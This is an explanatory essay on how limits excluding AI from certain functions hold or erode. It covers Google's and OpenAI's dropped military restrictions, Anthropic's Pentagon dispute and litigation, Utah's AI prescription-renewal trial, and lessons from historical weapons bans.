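In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems. Supporters of this view compare it with self-driving cars. They argue that once evidence shows the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

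Mills also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." But Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, a position that does not depend on how capable AI is.

Other executives objected to a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible". An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

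Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes AI governing society, but distinguishes this from AI completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He considers such automation clearly desirable in many cases, but would slow or stop some of it to protect jobs or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI by itself.

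He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him. Axios stood by its reporting.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing resembles the American test of sovereign power. It works well for easy cases such as driving a car, which is a task, and making laws, which is governing. Sentencing is harder to classify because a court completes it one case at a time, like a task, but each sentence uses the state's power over a citizen. Tasks can also add up to governing, as they would if one system decided every welfare claim.

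In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. By most definitions that would be governing, and even Moor would have objected if the systems chose the priorities themselves. Wang's and Altman's remarks are less specific than Amodei's distinction and do not settle whether an AI that set prison sentences would count as a handover.

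## How well exclusions hold over time

An exclusion can have a good argument behind it and still not last. The executives who argued in November 2026 about handing authority to AI lead companies that have already set limits on their own products, and several have since changed those limits.

It can fail in four ways:

| Failure | Example | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue | The old text and the new one |
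| Growing exceptions | The United Kingdom turned a ban on most fully automated decisions into a permission with safeguards | Each exception, but seldom their combined effect |
| Redefinition | OpenAI's "no autonomous weapons" became, in a contract, no autonomous weapons where policy requires human control | An unchanged slogan |
| Silent non-compliance | US military staff apparently used ChatGPT while OpenAI prohibited military use | Often nothing |

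A new definition can also narrow what counts as AI. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act counted statistical methods among the techniques that make a system AI. The final Act defines AI by whether a system infers how to produce its outputs, and the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 leave out very simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts from an average. A parole score that adds up a few points might therefore fall outside the Act, although a parole board would use it the same way under either definition. The text of IEC 61508 stayed the same while the technology changed, so a row written with expert systems in mind doesn't literally cover a neural network that shuts a valve.

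### Google's list

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. It let the contract lapse after roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition, according to Tom's Hardware. It also published a set of principles. Google's *AI Principles* listed four kinds of application that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks;
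- weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Only the weapons item on Google's list resembled a reserved function, since making weapons is lawful and other firms would go on doing it. The item on overall harm was a balancing test, and the last two items banned wrongful uses. Even the weapons item had a large gap, because the principal purpose of a general-purpose model is not to injure people, even if an army later uses it to do so. Google added that "this list may evolve", but did not say when or on what evidence.

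The list did cost Google potential business. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

Google replaced the principles in February 2025. The announcement, *Responsible AI*, doesn't mention the list. It cites a global competition for leadership in AI and argues that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security, among other aims. Instead of applying the list, Google would now assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", a test it had previously applied only to the first item. Google did not argue that AI weapons had become safer or that its earlier objection to them had been mistaken.

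In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Hundreds of employees protested again, but this time management didn't give way. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that layoffs have weakened technology workers and that Google has closed many of the internal mailing lists through which its employees once organised. The employees had been the main enforcers of the exclusion, which ended soon after they lost their bargaining power.

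Google still showed some restraint after the repeal. It left a $100 million Pentagon programme on drone swarms, officially for lack of resources, but according to Tom's Hardware, internal records reviewed by Bloomberg show that an ethics review came first. Such a decision can keep a company out of a project, but outsiders can't rely on the next review going the same way.

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 also did not keep AI out of the function. Palantir took over the work, and by 2026 American forces were using its Maven system throughout the war on Iran.

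### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses along with weapons development. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI removed the phrase in a rewrite that it said would make the policy clearer. The new version still prohibited customers from harming people, and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

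OpenAI said it changed the wording because the old version might have covered too much. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to protect open-source software, and a spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it was unclear whether the ban on "military" uses allowed this. The complaint is reasonable because the ban covered harmless cases, but OpenAI could have added an exception for defensive cybersecurity and kept the rest. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman told The Intercept that the new wording left room to support military operations, as long as the work did not involve developing weapons in a narrow sense.

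OpenAI's ban may not have been working. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. The site's review of custom chatbots built on ChatGPT suggested that American military personnel were already using them to speed up paperwork. This evidence is indirect, and paperwork is not warfare, but a customer who had noticed both things would have had little reason to take the ban seriously.

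### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had also loosened its terms for national security customers, but it kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on 26 February.

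*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defends the two prohibitions on different grounds. It calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. The US government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. More capable AI would make this worse, so the objection would still hold as AI improves.

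His main objection to fully autonomous weapons depended on how capable AI was. He wrote that today's systems are "simply not reliable enough" but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. He did not say how reliable a system would have to be, or who would judge.

The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The administration still rejected a limit set by a supplier, so the dispute was largely about authority. Similarly, nuclear-armed states that accept human control had voted against a resolution demanding it.

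On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government acted under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in different courts, and has so far won one case and lost the other.

Anthropic won in California on 27 August, when the judge found its designation as a supply chain risk to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In a passage quoted by Law&Crime, she also called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The ruling stopped the government from punishing the company so broadly for its limits, but did not oblige the government to accept them.

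On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning:

1. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product in order to deny its function.
2. No bad motive is necessary. What matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".
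3. Anthropic says it has no remote switch to turn Claude off, but it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version.
4. The Pentagon can't go on using an old version for ever.
5. So relying on Claude carries a risk that the law covers.

Judge Henderson replied in her dissent that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage" and should mean deliberate and deceptive subversion, not the open enforcement of contract terms. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the government's demands and becoming a security threat. On the majority's reading, training a model to respect an exclusion can count against the developer, and the government's case gets stronger the more reliably the model respects it.

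On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

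Anthropic has kept both prohibitions despite pressure to drop them. It told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But its refusal applies only to its own models, and the Pentagon quickly found other suppliers.

### The terms that rivals accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the day after Anthropic's refusal. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, including "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The published contract language permits use for "all lawful purposes". It bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

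The red line is unconditional, but the contract clause prohibits autonomous weapons only where American policy requires human control, and that policy already permits some of them. In effect, the Pentagon promised to follow rules that it already had to follow and could partly rewrite. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. But the published extract gives a date only for the directive on testing weapons, not for the policies that require human control.

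OpenAI relies more heavily on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and its own staff and software monitor their use. These limits could work better than a vague clause, because the Pentagon can't reinterpret where a model runs. But a cloud model could still choose targets and send the coordinates to a drone over a data link, so the monitoring has to catch that.

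Public criticism improved the terms on surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that the original contract did not deliver what OpenAI had claimed. On 2 March OpenAI announced an added clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using purchased personal data, the gap Amodei had described. Sam Altman later apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal, according to Nolan.

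Google's contract seems weaker. According to The Next Web, it states that the AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control". But The Decoder quotes another passage that denies Google the right to veto lawful government operations. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks. If so, the government can have exclusions removed on request.

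By May 2026, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to companies with such agreements to ask what the terms were (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Most citizens have no way to tell whether an exclusion still holds if even a senator has to ask for the terms.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Opening a reserved function to AI is not always a failure. American states let only licensed professionals prescribe medicines, a rule that excludes AI without naming it. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which the company Doctronic lets an AI system renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state has a programme that can suspend particular rules for a company for a limited period while officials monitor the results.

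The terms are fairly narrow:

- The system may renew a prescription that a clinician has already written, but not start a new treatment.
- It covers about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions, and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections.
- Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may issue renewals in that class by itself.
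- The trial lasts a year, and the company carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions.

A patient pays about $4. There is a reasonable case for the trial, because someone who can't get an appointment and runs out of blood pressure tablets may come to more harm than someone whose renewal nobody checked.

The evidence behind it is weaker than it sounds. Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. But renewing a prescription is a different task, and the system and the doctors could agree and both be wrong. The review of 250 renewals is closer to the right test. If the doctors find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 1.2%. That might be acceptable for an antihistamine. For a blood thinner, where a wrong dose can cause a fatal bleed, even a rate slightly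 below 1.2% would be far too high, and 250 renewals without a serious error can't rule it out.

Utah kept its rule rather than repealing it, and listed exceptions that expire on a set date. Prescribing then returns to people unless officials decide to continue the exceptions.

### Schelling on limits that hold

The economist Thomas Schelling asked why enemies in a war sometimes respect limits that nobody enforces. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he used the example of poison gas, which the European powers stockpiled in the Second World War but did not use against each other's armies. His explanation goes roughly like this:

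1. Both sides may prefer some limit to none, but they can hardly negotiate a detailed one while fighting.
2. Each therefore has to guess which limit the other expects.
3. They are most likely to guess alike if one limit stands out. "No gas" stands out, while "some gas" raises the question of how much, where and against whom.
4. If one side crosses such a limit, even slightly, the other will notice, and there is no obvious place to stop afterwards.
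5. So each side has a reason not to cross it at all.

Limits that last should therefore be simple, differ in kind from what lies beyond them, and be visible to everyone. The limit on bombing cities in the same war had none of these qualities. Germany and Britain at first mostly avoided bombing each other's cities, but keeping to that limit depended on where the bombs landed. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and within weeks both countries had abandoned the limit.

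A single word can make a limit easy to evade. In 1899 several powers promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating gases. In 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, which allowed their government to argue that they had fired no projectiles. Similarly, a lender barred from making "solely" automated decisions can argue that it complies because an employee glances at each computer-generated refusal before sending it.

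### What weapons bans have in common

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compares centuries of attempts to ban weapons in *Army of None* (2018). He concludes that success depends mainly on how horrible a weapon seems, how useful it is, and how many parties have to cooperate. Clear bans also work better than complicated restrictions. A church council banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, but soldiers found the weapon too useful to give up. In 1995, governments banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had come to depend on them.

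In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier ones against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Unlike a landmine, which is an object that campaigners can photograph beside a child it has injured, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, often with a software update. Many armed forces also expect it to be very useful. Rosert and Sauer therefore doubt that the earlier strategy will work again, and would prefer that governments require human control instead of defining a prohibited class of weapon.

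*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) warns campaigners not to rely on the claim that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians, because better machines might refute it. It favors the argument that letting an algorithm decide to kill someone violates human dignity. This advice applies to Anthropic's two prohibitions, because progress in AI will weaken the stated case against autonomous weapons but not the case against mass surveillance.

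The usefulness of a banned weapon can also change after governments have signed the ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all belonged to the landmine treaty for more than a decade when Russia's war in Ukraine made mines look valuable again. All five gave notice in 2025, and by February 2026 they had left. The cruelty of mines and the clarity of the treaty had not changed. The ban had lasted in those countries partly because they had not expected to need mines.

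The same questions give very different results for exclusions of AI:

| Exclusion | Simple and different in kind? | Can others see a breach? | Temptation to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans make nuclear launch decisions | Yes | No | Low, unless leaders fear a surprise attack |
| Machines may not select targets | Yes, but some ships' guns already do | Rarely | High |
| No decisions based solely on automated processing | Only on paper | Sometimes, through complaints and lawsuits | High, because automation saves staff |
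| Only judges impose sentences | Yes | They can see who signed, but not who wrote the reasons | Rising with caseloads |
| No AI therapists in Illinois | Fairly, although chatbots that nobody sells as therapy escape | Often, because clients know whom they talk to | High, because AI is cheap |

The nuclear pledge does well on simplicity and horror but badly on visibility. It has survived mainly because breaking it would gain a president very little. France, Britain and the United States have upheld their version since 2022, as far as anyone knows. By the reasoning that Littlewood and Strigini applied to software, someone who knew only that a pledge had lasted four years should give it about even odds of lasting another four. If nobody wanted to break it in that time, the four years are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's refusal has lasted less than a year, but it is stronger evidence of the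 company's commitment because a powerful customer was demanding the opposite.

A complicated exclusion can hold where someone inspects and enforces it. One example is nuclear regulators' reluctance to accept claims of less than one failure in 10,000. Reactor designers have to satisfy a regulator who can refuse a licence. Schelling's account would predict endless haggling over such a limit, because it is a matter of degree, but he was writing about enemies with no authority above them. Where nobody can inspect and enforce a limit, as with nuclear command, it depends more on its wording.

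### Designing an exclusion to last

Review dates help most when the reason for an exclusion depends on the state of the technology, but much depends on whether the exclusion lapses or continues if nobody acts. At the Hague in 1899, governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. The ban then lapsed, and when diplomats revived it in 1907, aircraft had begun to look useful and several great powers stayed out. Opponents of an exclusion that expires by default can end it by doing nothing, whereas someone has to argue for repeal if it continues by default, though it can then outlast the reasons for it. Utah's approach, in which only the permission expires, avoids some of this problem.

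OpenAI's experience suggests that leaving exceptions out of a rule can be worse than listing them in advance. Listing them makes the rule longer and less striking, which by Schelling's reasoning should weaken it. But OpenAI's ban on everything "military" covered work that the company considered valuable, and the company deleted the whole phrase. A short list of exceptions, such as cybersecurity and medical care for soldiers, might have removed the strongest argument for deletion. Exceptions should describe tasks that an outsider can recognise. An exception for uses with "appropriate" oversight is a poor one because whoever wants to use the AI will usually consider the oversight appropriate.

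A stated test for lifting an exclusion gives both sides something to measure. If Anthropic had said it would accept autonomous weapons once they misidentified no more targets than trained soldiers did in independent trials, the Pentagon could have offered evidence instead of an ultimatum. It might still have refused, since it objected to any supplier having a veto. Proposing a test also means agreeing to lift the exclusion once a machine passes, so an accuracy test is unsuitable for someone who would object even to an accurate autonomous weapon.

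None of this helps much if a rival will do the excluded work. The Pentagon needed only one capable supplier to accept its terms, and Google's managers could point out that several others already had. American competition law restricts agreements between competitors to refuse a customer, so companies can't easily solve this among themselves. Congress could bind every supplier and the Pentagon by writing the same limits into law. OpenAI took a small step in this direction when it asked the government to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies, but a shared contract clause still lasts only as long as the customer wants it.

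### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most ambitious attempt to hold rivals to the same limits began on 22 September 2025, when the journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations signed it. The signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They left the choice of lines to governments but suggested several, including bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and letting it impersonate people.

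Two days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. By early December 2026, governments had not reached the kind of agreement the signatories wanted. The General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command was not binding, and the understanding between Trump and Xi was vague.

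The deadline was tight but not unreasonable. In October 1996 Canada challenged other governments to ban landmines within little more than a year, and 122 of them signed a treaty in December 1997. But the treaty banned one kind of object that everybody could recognise, and the United States, Russia and China did not sign it. A treaty on AI could also start without the largest powers, and might in time make some uses disreputable. However, it would not bind the United States or China, where most of the companies that build the most capable systems are based.
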